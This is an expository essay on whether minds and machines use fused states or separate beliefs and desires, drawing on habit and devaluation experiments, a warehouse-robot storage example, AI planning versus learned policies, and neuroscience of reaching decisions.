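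Chen's own game includes signals with two parts. Suppose a predator is either near or far, and either to the east or to the west. The sender sees both facts, but only the receiver can feel the wind. If the predator is near, the receiver should run directly away from it. If it is far, the best direction depends on both its position and the wind. In a tidy code, one part of the signal indicates near or far and the other indicates east or west. "East" describes the same fact whether the predator is near or far, and the other part marks whether the receiver can act on it immediately. Chen treats the "near" part as an imperative marker and the "far" part as an indicative one.

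The players can do equally well with a messier code, in which the part that means "east" when the predator is near means "west" when it is far. The receiver can still find the right act from the whole signal, but that part no longer describes anything by itself. There are 16 such codes and only 8 tidy ones. In Chen's simulations of learning, about a third of the pairs that reached a perfect code reached a tidy one. Nobody could tell the two kinds of code apart from the receiver's choices, since all of them are correct. Someone would have to change part of the arrangement, for example by replacing one part of a signal, and observe what else changed.

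### What happens when a rat stops wanting the food?

*Outcome devaluation* is an experiment of this kind. It changes how much an animal wants something without changing what the animal has learned about getting it. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) credits the standard version to Adams and Dickinson, who worked with rats.

A hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenters then make the pellets unattractive, away from the lever, either by letting the rat eat them until it has had enough or by giving it pellets along with lithium chloride, which makes it feel sick. Finally, they put the rat back with the lever and count how often it presses. They withhold pellets during this test because otherwise the rat could learn afresh that pressing now brings something unpleasant, and even a completely automatic response would fade.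 Without pellets, the rat can cut back only by combining what it learned earlier about the lever with how it now feels about the food.

After moderate training, rats press a lever less for devalued food than for food they still want, as we would expect if they represented what the lever does separately from how much they value the result. After extensive training, they keep pressing for food they no longer want. Psychologists call this a habit, a response that the surroundings trigger regardless of how much the animal currently values the outcome.

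A habit fits the idea of a fused state fairly well. The overtrained rat behaves as though it had a single state that both represents the box as a place where pressing is rewarded and makes the rat press. On Millikan's account, fused states evolved before separate beliefs and desires, but in the overtrained rat a fused state seems to replace separate ones with practice. If so, an animal that has beliefs and desires can still form new fused states throughout its life.

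The effect has limits even in rats. Rats that can choose between two responses during training stay sensitive to the value of the outcome even after extensive practice. The successful demonstrations of habit used just one response and one reward.

### Why is it so hard to give people habits?

By 2018 only one published experiment had shown the same shift in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues (2009) trained 31 people to press keys for M&Ms or Fritos when they saw certain patterns on a screen. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. People who had trained for one day pressed less for that snack afterward, but those who had trained for three days kept pressing.

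de Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce a similar effect, in experiments conducted between 2011 and 2016. The last two were attempts to repeat Tricomi's study.

| Task | People | Less training | More training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per cue | 33 trials per cue |
| Pressing a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per cue | 48 or 96 trials per cue |
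| Pressing keys to win symbolic coins | 43 | 32 trials per cue | 160 trials per cue (same people) |
| Pressing keys for snacks, New York | 64 | about 1,900 presses | about 8,600 presses |
| Pressing keys for snacks, Amsterdam | 51 | about 2,100 presses | about 11,400 presses |

In the shock experiment, a signal on one side of the screen warned of a shock to the wrist on that side, and pressing the pedal on the same side prevented it. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the participant that this wrist was safe. Responses to the signal for that wrist fell by 74 percent on average, compared with 2 percent for the other, and extra training made no significant difference. In the noise experiment, the corresponding responses fell by 79 percent, and people with 96 trials per cue were no less flexible than people with four.

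The other three experiments had the same result. People kept responding more for what they still wanted, whether they had trained a little or a lot, and in each experiment the data favoured, by a factor of about four, the view that the amount of training made no difference. The Amsterdam group added a speeded test in which participants were to respond only for the snack they preferred. Out of 27 opportunities for each snack, they pressed about 22 times for the preferred one and fewer than three times for the other.

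Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues ran larger follow-ups and also found no effect of training length. But most of their participants, in both training groups, kept pressing for the snack they had just eaten their fill of. Both teams concluded that one day of training on the task is enough to create a habit.

*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) suggests that many of these people still wanted the food. They didn't have to eat it straight away, and might have been saving it for later. So the researchers replaced the snacks with money, and devalued one outcome by turning it from a gain into a loss. Of 107 participants, 71 clearly changed their behaviour, and most of the other 36 changed theirs somewhat. Extra training again did not make people less flexible. Of the 52 people with three days of training, 40 clearly changed their behaviour,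 compared with 31 of the 55 with one day.

They also found that people who still liked the devalued outcome were less likely to stop responding for it, both in their own data and in the two earlier datasets they reanalysed. The correlations were modest, between 0.20 and 0.32, so incomplete devaluation probably doesn't explain everyone who kept pressing. But it still casts doubt on the claim that people form habits in a day.

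In another test, experimenters keep the reward attractive but change the rules so that responding prevents it from arriving. A habitual response should continue anyway. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, report that this test does not detect habits in people either.

None of this shows that people lack habits. In one diary study, habits took an average of 66 days to form, with a range from 18 to 254, so three days in a laboratory may be far too short. In a field experiment that de Wit and colleagues describe, people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema ate stale popcorn there, but the habit did not predict how much they ate in a meeting room. Stale popcorn is a kind of devalued outcome, and the cinema setting apparently kept people eating it.

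*A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* comes closer to the rat result. It reports that longer training on a phone game played in daily life did reduce people's sensitivity to devaluation. But the most engaged players, who had the most practice and the most rewards, were more likely to stay flexible, so repetition can't be the whole explanation.

Time pressure also reveals habits. Hardwick and colleagues taught people four pairings of a cue with a response, over either one session or four days, and then switched two of them. People with more practice gave the old responses by mistake more often, but only when they had to respond very quickly. With slightly longer to prepare, they did as well as everybody else. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues argue that people who can take their time may override a habit, so a self-paced test will miss it. This seems the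 most likely explanation of the failures in people. It implies that the same person can have both an automatic response and a more flexible way of choosing, and that a fraction of a second may determine which one controls her behaviour.

### What can devaluation not show?

A creature that keeps responding for an outcome after devaluation may have a fused state, but there are other possible explanations. The devaluation may have failed, so that the creature still wants the outcome, as seems to have happened with some of the snack eaters. Or the creature may have separate beliefs and desires but lack the belief it needs. Someone who doesn't know which key produces popcorn won't know to stop pressing it when she no longer wants popcorn. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to do badly on these tests, and in one study their failures were associated with poor knowledge of which response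 led to which outcome, but not with how well they knew which response went with which cue. That counts against the earlier interpretation that their failures were a sign of unusually strong habits.

Suppose people learn that the left key brings popcorn and the right key M&Ms, and separately learn that a certain picture goes with popcorn. Showing them the picture makes them favour the left key, even if they have just eaten their fill of popcorn. This takes very little training, and without the picture they press the left key less once they are full of popcorn. The picture was never a signal to press anything, so it presumably works by bringing popcorn to mind. Their choice is then insensitive to how much they want the food but still depends on which food the key brings, whereas a simple link between a cue and a response would involve neither.

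Sensitivity to devaluation doesn't rule out fusion either. Imagine a rat that presses a lever whenever a light comes on, provided that it is hungry. Artiga notes, following Millikan, that its state would still count as fused, because hunger only switches a fixed response on or off. After a large meal, the rat would stop pressing without relying on any belief about what the lever produces. Experimenters can rule out a general hunger switch by filling the rat up on one food and checking that it still works for another, since such a switch would turn off both responses. A rat with a separate switch for each food would still pass this check, but the more switches we have to suppose, the more attractive the explanation by beliefs and desires becomes.

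Devaluation alone does not test whether the creature can use the descriptive part of the state for another purpose, as the separability criterion requires. One experiment that de Wit and colleagues discuss comes fairly close to testing this. Over six days, people practised some responses 144 times and others 36 times. On the seventh day, the experimenters showed them pairs of outcomes, one still valuable and one not, and asked them to press the key for the valuable one. They did equally well with both sets of responses. The original cues were absent, so this doesn't measure the strength of any habits they had formed, but it shows that extra practice had not erased what they knew about the results of their actions.

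This doesn't settle where that knowledge was. A practised person might have both a fused state that produces the response and an ordinary belief about what the response achieves. When she answers a question about the outcome, she could be using only the belief. To find out, an experimenter would have to disable or alter the state that drives the response and see whether the knowledge survives. This is difficult in a living brain, but researchers can attempt comparable tests on language models.

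## When is a fused state cheaper than a separate belief and desire?

A practised person may have both a fused state and an ordinary belief about what her response achieves. That belief, combined with the right desire, could guide the response without the fused state, so it isn't obvious why her mind would keep using the fused state. A common answer is that fused states take fewer resources to store or use.

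### Millikan's argument from economy

Millikan's rule of thumb is that fused states persist wherever they work at least as well as separate ones would. One way to work better is by needing fewer resources, as in her example of human intentions. Suppose a woman has decided to take the nine o'clock train on Friday. Something in her brain has to get her to the station, and she also has to take her absence into account when a friend suggests lunch that day. Her brain could store a separate belief that she will be away, but Millikan argues that this would waste space and require extra mechanisms when the brain could use the intention again as a description of the future. The brain would also have to update the belief whenever her plans changed.

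This is plausible, but the intention saves space because it has two uses. The hen's food call has only one use, so it saves the chick the machinery for working out what to do. And if the woman can reason about lunch without doing anything about the train, it is doubtful that her intention passes the separability test for a fused state.

Avoiding duplication can also be a reason to have separate beliefs. Someone with only fused states would need one that sends her to the hall closet when it rains, another for when Susan wants her umbrella back, and another for when she needs a prop for a play. Each would have to repeat the umbrella's location, which a single belief stores once. We can partly calculate how many uses a fact must have before it is more efficient to store it separately.

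### A worked example

A hypothetical warehouse robot can be in any of 1,000 situations, such as standing at a particular shelf. In each one, it can take any of 10 actions, and each action always has the same result. People may send it to any of *G* loading bays, so it has *G* possible goals.

In the fused design, the robot has a table of 1,000 entries for each goal, giving the best action in every situation. It decides what to do by looking up one entry. An entry such as "at shelf 212, turn left" describes the robot's location and directs its action, but doesn't include where a left turn leads.

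In the split design, the robot's world model stores the result of every action in every situation. This takes 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 entries, but the same model works for every goal, so a new goal adds only a description of the bay.

| Goals | Entries in the fused design | Entries in the split design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10,001 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 10,010 |
| 11 | 11,000 | 10,011 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 10,100 |

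The two designs need equal storage when 1,000*G* = 10,000 + *G*, or at just over ten goals. With other numbers, they need equal storage when the number of goals is close to the number of actions, and the number of situations hardly matters.

The fused robot is faster, though, because it needs only one lookup, however many goals it has and however far away the bay is. The split robot has to search. If it looks three actions ahead, it has 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 sequences to try, and it will miss any bay that is further away. Looking six actions ahead would mean trying a million sequences. If the robot kept track of the situations it had already reached, it would never need to follow more than the 10,000 stored transitions.

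A planner can gain some of this speed by storing its own results. It could work backwards from a bay and fill in the best action for all 1,000 situations by going through its 10,000 transitions once. A three-step search follows 1,110 transitions (10 for the first step, 100 for the second and 1,000 for the third), so the table would save time overall after about ten decisions. If three of 100 bays account for most of the robot's trips, it could keep its world model, 100 descriptions and tables for those three bays. That takes 13,100 entries, compared with 100,000 for a full set of tables. The robot would be fast on most trips and could still reach any bay. This may be why a practised person keeps both kinds of state.

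A robot that chooses a table according to its destination still has a separate goal, as Toto did. The fusion is within each table, which doesn't record what the robot knows separately from what it is trying to reach. If someone adds a new bay, the robot can't use its existing tables to work out how to get there.

### What the example leaves out

The first omission is the number of trials needed for learning. To fill in its world model, the robot has to try each action once in each situation, which takes 10,000 trials and then serves every goal. Without a model, it would have to learn the best actions for each bay separately, by trial and error. The AI researcher Beren Millidge gives a more extreme case in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*. A chess program that plans needs only the rules and a lot of computing, while a program that learns to pick good moves directly has to see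 millions of games. However, if a teacher showed the robot the right action in every situation, 1,000 lessons would be enough for one goal.

The example also treats every table entry as independent. Ten on-off sensors can distinguish 1,024 situations, about as many as the robot has, but twenty can distinguish about a million and thirty about a billion. In *Universal Planning* (1989), Matthew Ginsberg used this growth to argue against "universal plans", which fix an action for every possible situation. He compared the number of possible plans with the number of electronic circuits of a given size. There are so many more plans than small circuits that a typical plan for *n* sensors needs on the order of 2ⁿ logic gates, and compressing the table does not help in general.

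That result applies to typical plans, and the plans people and animals need are probably not typical. *Towards Efficient Universal* (2000) recounts that Marcel Schoppers, who coined the term "universal plan", defended the approach largely by pointing out that planning problems have structure. For example, the first step towards most bays from anywhere in a warehouse aisle may be to go to the end of the aisle, so one rule can replace thousands of entries. But structure can also make a world model smaller, since one rule about what a left turn does can replace 1,000 transitions.

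Whether a fused state is simpler than a separate belief and desire depends on the task. The rules of chess are short, but Ginsberg notes that moving one piece by a single square can completely change which move is best, so a compact table of good moves is unlikely. A fused state may be simpler for catching a ball. On one well-known account, a fielder runs so that the ball appears to rise at a steady speed, which is a much simpler rule than predicting the ball's flight.

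Finally, the example assumes that the warehouse never changes. If a shelf collapses across an aisle, the split robot needs to correct only the few transitions that lead through that spot, while a robot with ready-made tables may have wrong entries for every bay beyond the blockage.

Some changes also call for responses that nobody would have thought to store. In Ginsberg's example, someone is trying to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. He might carry both blocks at once, or shut the baby in the bathroom until he has finished. The right response depends on details such as whose baby it is.

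Ginsberg did not object to working out responses in advance for all the reasonably likely situations, as long as the agent could plan when something else happened. Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, replied that stored reactions reduce average response time but take up more storage. He disliked both extremes but defended using more space. So they disagreed mainly about how much to store, and neither had a general way to weigh an extra stored response against an extra step of search. The same difficulty affects evolutionary explanations of planning, such as Armin Schulz's in *The Evolution of Representational Decision Making*, where explicit goals are useful because they let a creature compute its response instead of storing a table. The review *Efficient Cognition*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, objects that Schulz has no common measure for storage and computation.

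### Millidge on learned machines

Millidge makes a similar case about trained AI systems in *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023). The title refers to the orthogonality thesis, a claim in AI safety that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. Millidge distinguishes orthogonality in design, where engineers could build an intelligent system for any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, where one system could switch to any goal while it is running. In the warehouse, engineers could fill in a table for any bay, but a robot with only the table for bay 3 can't switch to bay 4.

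A split design has both kinds of orthogonality. Many trained systems have only the first, which Millidge explains by saying that the second takes too much computation. In *model-free reinforcement learning*, a system learns from rewards without planning through a world model. It may learn a policy directly, or a *value function*, which estimates how much future reward to expect from each situation. Either one depends on the rewards used in training, so a policy that earns one kind of reward may do very badly if the reward changes. But the system doesn't have to plan at every decision. Millidge calls this *amortizing* the computation, because the system does a large amount of it once, during training, and each later decision takes little.

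A system can become even more specialised if only reward shapes what it learns, because it then keeps the information that helped it earn that reward and loses the rest. A robot trained this way to reach bay 3 might never learn the layout of the far end of the warehouse, and giving it a new goal later would not give it that knowledge. To be ready for any goal, a system would have to learn and store a great deal that is useless for its present one. Millidge therefore places the fully split design at one end of a trade-off between generality and the resources a system needs, and expects most systems, like people, to be less than fully split.

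Several readers objected that the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is possible, so the resources a design requires cannot refute it. That seems right, and Millidge conceded that his idea needed a better name. The argument bears on whether anyone could replace a harmful goal after training without damaging what the system knows, but it gives no reason to think that a capable system couldn't have such a goal.

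The argument also gives only the direction of a trade-off, with no measurements of its size. In the comments on *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a reply that appears to be Millidge's says there are no good models yet of how to divide a fixed amount of computing between planning and learned responses. In practice, engineers often combine the two. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go, searches through possible moves, but a learned policy guides which moves it considers and a learned value function evaluates positions without playing them out. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes another combination, in which a system practises inside its own world model until it has a policy that works without planning, much as the warehouse planner fills in its own tables.

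### Do changing goals reverse the balance?

A general-purpose system has many goals, and people keep giving it new ones. By the arithmetic above, this should favour the split design, at least in storage.

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a fairly direct test in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*. They trained six systems on recordings of a dot moving around two rooms joined by a door. One system learned to predict the results of its movements and planned with those predictions, while the other five learned policies. With three million steps of good recordings, the planner reached its target about 80 percent of the time, and the policies reached theirs 86 to 100 percent of the time. When data were scarce, the planner did better than the policies, reaching almost half its targets after training on a few thousand steps.

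The researchers then changed the task from reaching a place to avoiding a pursuer. For the planner, they only had to reverse the sign of its objective, so that it maximized distance instead of minimizing it. Four of the policies could not attempt the new task because they accepted only a place to reach as an instruction. The fifth had learned to move in any direction through its internal map of situations, so the researchers could reverse its direction, but it evaded the pursuer less well than the planner did. In a separate set of mazes, every system could learn to solve a single fixed layout, but only the planner reliably solved unfamiliar ones.

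These results support the view that new goals and new surroundings favour a split design. But the planner ran about 100 times slower than the policies, and all the tasks were simple navigation.

Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026), in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search*, show that a system can handle many goals without searching. They started with a trained world model that chose actions by search. For each plan, it generated 300 candidate action sequences and refined them 30 times, which took 45,000 predictions. They left the world model's weights unchanged and trained a small network to replace the search. The network receives the present situation, a picture of the desired one and the number of steps remaining, and immediately produces the next action.

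Training took about 20 minutes for each task, and each decision then took 100 to 130 times less computation. The network matched or beat the search in seven of eight comparisons. When moving a cube with a simulated robot arm, the network succeeded 99 percent of the time and the search 67 percent. The network was weaker at pushing a T-shaped block into position, where its success rate fell from 94 percent for goals 5 steps away to 70 percent for goals 50 steps away.

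Part of the network's advantage may come from observing the scene after every action, whereas the search in the main comparison carried out 25 actions before observing again. But the saving in computation doesn't depend on this, and it shows that a system can pursue varied goals without the computation that planning requires.

But this network takes its goal as an input, which an operator can change by supplying a different picture. The network answers without searching, yet its goal remains separate from what it has learned about moving the cube, so the two are not fused. Millidge's reason for expecting systems to compute their answers in advance is therefore a weaker reason for expecting them to fuse goals with knowledge. Fusion saves something extra mainly when a system has so few goals, or such stable ones, that it gains nothing from accepting them as an input.

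Still, the only goal the network accepts is to make the scene match a picture. Telling it to avoid something would require more training or a different design, as it did for four of the policies that Sobal and colleagues tested. A planner could take such an instruction immediately. One compromise is to have a learned network propose plans and the world model check them. *LeFlow* (2026) does this because searching from scratch for each goal reuses nothing from earlier searches.

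An agent that does well at many varied goals also has to learn more about the effects of its actions than the robot that learned only the way to bay 3. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, in environments an agent can fully observe, any agent that does well enough at a sufficiently varied set of goals must have learned an accurate model of what its actions do. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their surroundings and to agents that choose their actions partly at random. However, the proofs recover the model from the agent's choices, so the agent may not store it as a separate part that an engineer could replace.

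## Does the brain keep perception, value and action apart?

Neuroscientists can look for separate stores of knowledge and goals in the brains of animals and people, instead of relying only on the choices they make. They record from brain cells during decisions and study which abilities people lose or keep after brain damage.

On the older view, the brain perceives the situation, then decides what to do, then moves the body. Suppose a woman sees a cup of coffee and a glass of water on a table. Her visual system identifies and locates the objects, and a central system compares how much she wants each one. Her motor system plans a reach only after that comparison. *How action selection can be embodied* calls this the "sandwich model", with thought as the filling between perception and action, and adds that very few scientists would now explicitly defend it. The model resembles a split design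 because facts about the table and desires for drinks start out separate and are combined in the central system.

### How possible actions compete

Paul Cisek, a neuroscientist at the University of Montréal, proposed a different account, the *affordance competition hypothesis*, named after Gibson's affordances. When the woman sees the cup and the glass, groups of cells in the movement areas of her brain begin to specify a reach towards each. The groups inhibit each other, so as one becomes more active, the other weakens. Signals from elsewhere in the brain favour one reach or the other, depending on how thirsty she is or whether she has a rule against coffee in the evening. When one group becomes active enough, her arm starts to move. The same cells go on guiding the reach, so if somebody takes the glass away, the competition can start again while her hand is in the air.

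On this account, deciding between the drinks and planning the reaches are a single process with no central location. Rounis and Humphreys (2015), in *Limb apraxia and the "affordance competition hypothesis"*, explain that the areas involved are connected in both directions, so a preference that emerges in one spreads to the others. A choice based on something eye-catching might begin in the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, and one based on an abstract rule in the frontal cortex.

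A competing reach plan looks quite like a fused state. It varies with where the glass is, grows stronger the more the woman wants water, and moves her arm if it wins. But the hypothesis allows separate parts to feed into the plan. *Computational mechanism underlying switching of motor actions* (Zhong, Pouratian and Christopoulos, 2025) presents a computer model of the hypothesis in which one set of simulated cells represents where the targets are, another the reward to expect from each direction, and a third the effort. A set of planning cells combines all three into a single measure of how desirable each reach is. A programmer could change the expected rewards without changing the target positions. The model therefore fuses description and direction only at its last stage, and evidence that real movement areas fuse them too would not show that the rest of the brain does.

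### Do monkeys plan two reaches at once?

The best-known evidence for the hypothesis comes from Cisek and John Kalaska's *Neural correlates of reaching decisions in dorsal premotor cortex* (2005). They recorded from the dorsal premotor cortex, which helps to prepare arm movements, while a monkey saw two possible targets and waited for a further cue to identify the right one. Many cells in this area fire most before reaches in a particular direction, called their preferred direction. Of the direction-sensitive cells that were active during the task, 43 percent fired if either target was near their preferred direction. Together the cells carried two directional signals, one for each reach, and later activity reflected the selection between them. If planning began only after a decision, there should have been no reach signals until the cue.

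However, Cisek and Kalaska recorded single cells and averaged over many trials, which can be misleading. A monkey might always start by planning a reach to the right, then switch if the cue favours the left. A cell that prefers rightward reaches would then fire during the wait on every trial, including those that ended with a reach to the left. The averages would suggest that the monkey had planned both reaches at once, although it planned only one at a time.

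*Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task* (Dekleva, Kording and Miller, 2018) tested this possibility by recording from many cells at once, so that each trial could be interpreted by itself. Two monkeys moved a cursor towards one of two targets on opposite sides of a screen. Both targets appeared for about a second and vanished, then the correct one reappeared. When the researchers averaged over trials, they also seemed to find two plans. They then compared the activity at each moment of the wait with activity from trials that had only one target. In simulations of monkeys planning both reaches, 84 to 87 percent of the activity passed a threshold for a double plan. In the two real monkeys, only 6 and 3 percent did, hardly more than when there was a single target (3 and 1 percent).

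The monkeys' first plan also predicted which target they would take on the one trial in ten when they had a free choice, and which mistakes they would make on the other trials. So in this task, at least, the premotor cortex seems to have held one plan and sometimes replaced it. *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex* gives Cisek more support. When monkeys were less certain which way to reach, premotor cells for the direction they did not choose were more active, while cells in the primary motor cortex showed no such effect.

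Dekleva and colleagues' result is a serious problem for the idea that the brain specifies several reaches in parallel. It is much less of a problem for the idea of fused states, because one plan can describe and direct as well as two can. The result doesn't support the sandwich model either, because the monkeys were planning a reach before they knew which one would be correct.

Recent work on people partly supports the competition idea. Zhong and colleagues asked volunteers to reach for targets with a joystick. In one task, a third of the trials included a signal to stop, and in another, a third required switching to a different target. If people switch by first stopping, those who expect to switch should start a little more slowly, as people do when they expect to stop. The volunteers started more slowly when they might have to stop, but not when they might have to switch.

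In the middle of a reach, people took longer to switch to a target they had already seen and passed over than to one that appeared unexpectedly. Six further volunteers showed the same difference when neither target carried a reward, so disappointment at losing the better target can't be the whole reason. Zhong and colleagues suggest that two known targets compete directly, whereas a separate braking mechanism cancels the reach when the new target is a surprise. They inferred this from reaction times and their model and did not record brain activity.

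### Cells that track both juice and eye movements

Six years before Cisek and Kalaska's experiment, Platt and Glimcher (1999), in *Neural correlates of decision variables in parietal cortex*, found signs of value in an area that most researchers associated with attention or eye movements. They recorded from the lateral intraparietal area while monkeys looked at a central light with a target on either side. The light then changed colour to indicate which target the monkey should look at to earn juice. The researchers changed how much juice each eye movement earned from one block of trials to the next. A monkey might get 0.26 millilitres for looking at a target in one block and 0.09 for looking at the same target in another, while the lights and the movement stayed the same.

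Of 40 cells in three monkeys, 62.5 percent responded to the amount of juice at some point in the trial, and 87.5 percent to which movement the monkey made. Across the whole group of cells, juice had a clear effect only before the light changed colour, when the monkey did not yet know where to look. After that, the movement had the stronger effect. In a second test, with 20 cells in two monkeys, the researchers varied how often each movement was correct, from 20 to 80 percent of trials. Three quarters of the cells tracked this probability, and all 20 tracked the movement.

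Supporters of affordance competition cite results like these because signals related to both value and movement appear in the same cells. But Platt and Glimcher interpreted their results using decision theory, in which a rational chooser multiplies the possible gain from an action by its probability. They proposed that the brain stores estimates of what each action leads to and combines them with the value of each outcome. This is much closer to practical inference, which keeps facts and goals separate, than to a fused state. The cells they recorded might receive the results of this calculation, in which case the recordings don't show whether the brain represents likely outcomes and their values separately elsewhere.

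### Why mixed cells are not the same as fused states

*Integration of Sensory and Reward Information during Perceptual Decision-Making* (Rorie, Gao and colleagues, 2010) describes single cells in the same parietal area that carry both what a monkey sees and what reward it expects. Information that one cell mixes may be easy to recover from several, so such a cell is not necessarily a fused state.

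Suppose two cells, A and B, both fire 20 times a second when the monkey plans to look left for a small amount of juice. Planning to look right adds 10 to each cell's rate. A large amount of juice adds 10 to cell A's rate but subtracts 10 from cell B's.

| Movement | Juice | Cell A | Cell B | A plus B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Small | 20 | 20 | 40 | 0 |
| Left | Large | 30 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
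| Right | Small | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Right | Large | 40 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

A researcher who recorded only cell A could not tell whether a rate of 30 meant left with a large amount of juice or right with a small one. But the sum of the two cells' rates depends only on the movement, and the difference depends only on the juice. Another cell that added the two rates would therefore receive information about the movement alone, even though the rate of each of the original two also depends on the juice. If both cells responded to juice in the same way, nothing downstream could separate movement from juice.

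Mixing can be useful. In 2013, Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported that cells in the monkey prefrontal cortex often respond to particular combinations of task features, and argued that this makes it easier for other cells to pick out whatever a task requires. So a brain that keeps its facts and goals available for many purposes might have many such cells.

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, because they may be able to decode information that the animal can't use separately, as with the squirrel that can only run from a hawk. In an email posted on a forum under the heading *Affordance Competition Hypothesis*, Cisek points out that if a signal represented whatever could be decoded from it, a runner's heartbeat would represent her running speed.

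In people, predicting physical events and planning actions seem to use some of the same brain cells. In *A Unified World Model in Human Posterior Parietal Cortex*, a participant did two physical reasoning tasks, one with towers and one with videos, and was also asked to intend to touch or pull something. Some of the cells that responded more to the physics tasks than to control tasks were also active during the intended actions. But a person can reason about a tower without intending to touch it, so the shared cells can evidently serve a purely descriptive task.

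Bougou, Gamez and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical and Context-Dependent Encoding of Actions*, recorded from two paralysed people as they watched hand actions or intended to perform them. Cells in the parietal cortex used a common code for both, whereas the motor cortex responded strongly to intended actions and only weakly to watched ones. The closer an area is to the muscles, the more its activity seems to depend on the person's own intention to act. Chatzimichail, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic population coding of kinematic structure across executed and observed actions*, recorded 433 cells in the monkey premotor cortex. The patterns for performing and watching a grasp partly overlapped and changed throughout the movement.

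### Cisek's argument from evolution

Cisek also has a historical reason to doubt that the brain divides neatly into perception, thought and action. *Resynthesizing behavior through phylogenetic refinement* (Cisek, 2019) traces the division to philosophers such as Plato and Descartes, who believed in a nonphysical mind. Such a mind would need one channel for sensing the world and another for acting on it. Scientists later replaced the nonphysical mind with a physical process called cognition, but they still placed it between perception and action.

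Cisek recommends starting from how nervous systems evolved. The first nerve cells appeared roughly 750 to 800 million years ago, and some of them both sensed and moved. When something touched the outer end of the cell, the inner end contracted and pulled the body away. Early animals also had simple loops for getting food. An animal short of nutrients moved about at random, which tended to bring it somewhere richer, where it stopped. Each evolutionary change has to work within an existing animal, so evolution can't redesign such a system from scratch. Cisek therefore sees the history of the nervous system, including the mammalian brain with its large cortex, as the gradual extension of these loops further into the world.

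This is a good reason not to expect the brain to look like something an engineer planned from scratch. But it doesn't show that the brain's parts are still fused, because parts also split during that history. Sensing and moving began in a single cell, and later animals had separate cells for each and others to coordinate them. Cisek accepts that real distinctions between systems can arise this way and asks only that theories explain how they grew out of something unified. That fits Millikan's view that fused states came first, though neither view settles how far the separation went.

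### What happens across the brain when a mouse decides?

Most of the recordings so far came from one or two areas the researchers chose in advance. The International Brain Laboratory, a group of laboratories in Europe and the United States, set out to record from almost the whole mouse brain. In *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025) report recordings from 139 mice in 12 laboratories, with 699 probe insertions reaching 279 brain areas.

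Each mouse saw a striped patch on the left or right of a screen and had to turn a wheel with its front paws to move the patch to the centre. A correct turn earned a drop of water, and a wrong one brought a burst of noise and a two-second wait. For a while the patch appeared on one side 80 percent of the time, then it appeared mostly on the other. The mice chose correctly on about 81 percent of trials. When the patch was invisible, they still chose correctly 59 percent of the time, because they had learned which side was currently more likely.

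The side of the patch affected only 0.5 percent of cells in the first tenth of a second, mainly in visual areas but also in parts of the midbrain and hindbrain. In the last tenth of a second before the wheel moved, about 4 percent of cells, spread across the cortex, midbrain, hindbrain and cerebellum, responded differently depending on which way the mouse would turn it. Signals related to movement and reward were even more widespread. The researchers could estimate the wheel's speed from 163 of the 201 areas they analysed, and could tell from nearly every area whether the mouse had just received water.

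These results count strongly against any theory in which one central system makes the decisions. Perception still began somewhat earlier and in fewer places than action, as the older picture would suggest, before the two overlapped. Signals about the patch reached the visual part of the thalamus after about 34 milliseconds and the primary visual cortex after about 42, but took 100 to 120 to appear in midbrain and hindbrain areas that also tracked the choice.

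The reward signals are harder to interpret. Much of the activity after a reward rose and fell about ten times a second, in time with the mice licking up their water, so it may have reflected tongue movements more than the water's value. The researchers suggest comparing activity during the same movements after a mouse has drunk its fill, a form of outcome devaluation. The rewards were also the same on both sides, so the mice never had to choose between different outcomes. The experiment is therefore much more informative about seeing and choosing than about whether the brain separates facts from goals.

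Recordings also can't show which brain areas are necessary for a decision. Meshulam and colleagues note that silencing an area that seemed important has sometimes had little effect on what the animal did. Studies of people with brain damage do provide evidence about this, because they show what a person can still do when part of the system is missing.

### Seeing a slot and posting a card

In the 1990s, David Milner and Melvyn Goodale argued that the visual system has two main pathways. The *ventral stream* runs to the temporal lobes and supports recognising things, and the *dorsal stream* runs to the parietal lobes and guides movements. Their most famous evidence came from a woman known as D.F., who could no longer recognise shapes after carbon monoxide poisoning. She did very poorly when they asked her to hold a card at the same angle as a slot, but when they asked her to post the card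 through the slot, she turned it to the right angle as she reached. Some people with damage to the parietal lobes have the opposite problem, and can describe an object but reach for it clumsily.

Researchers often cite these patients to show that the brain separates perception from action, but they are also some of the best evidence for something like fused states in people. Whatever guided D.F.'s hand registered the slot's angle and turned her wrist to fit it, but she could not use that information to report or match the angle. In healthy people, a similar state probably guides the hand while a separate percept is available for thought.

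However, the state that guided D.F.'s hand was not completely fused. She posted the card because someone asked her to, and presumably would not have done so otherwise. Like the robot Toto, she seems to have had a goal that someone else could change, even though the information she used to pursue it was tied to movement.

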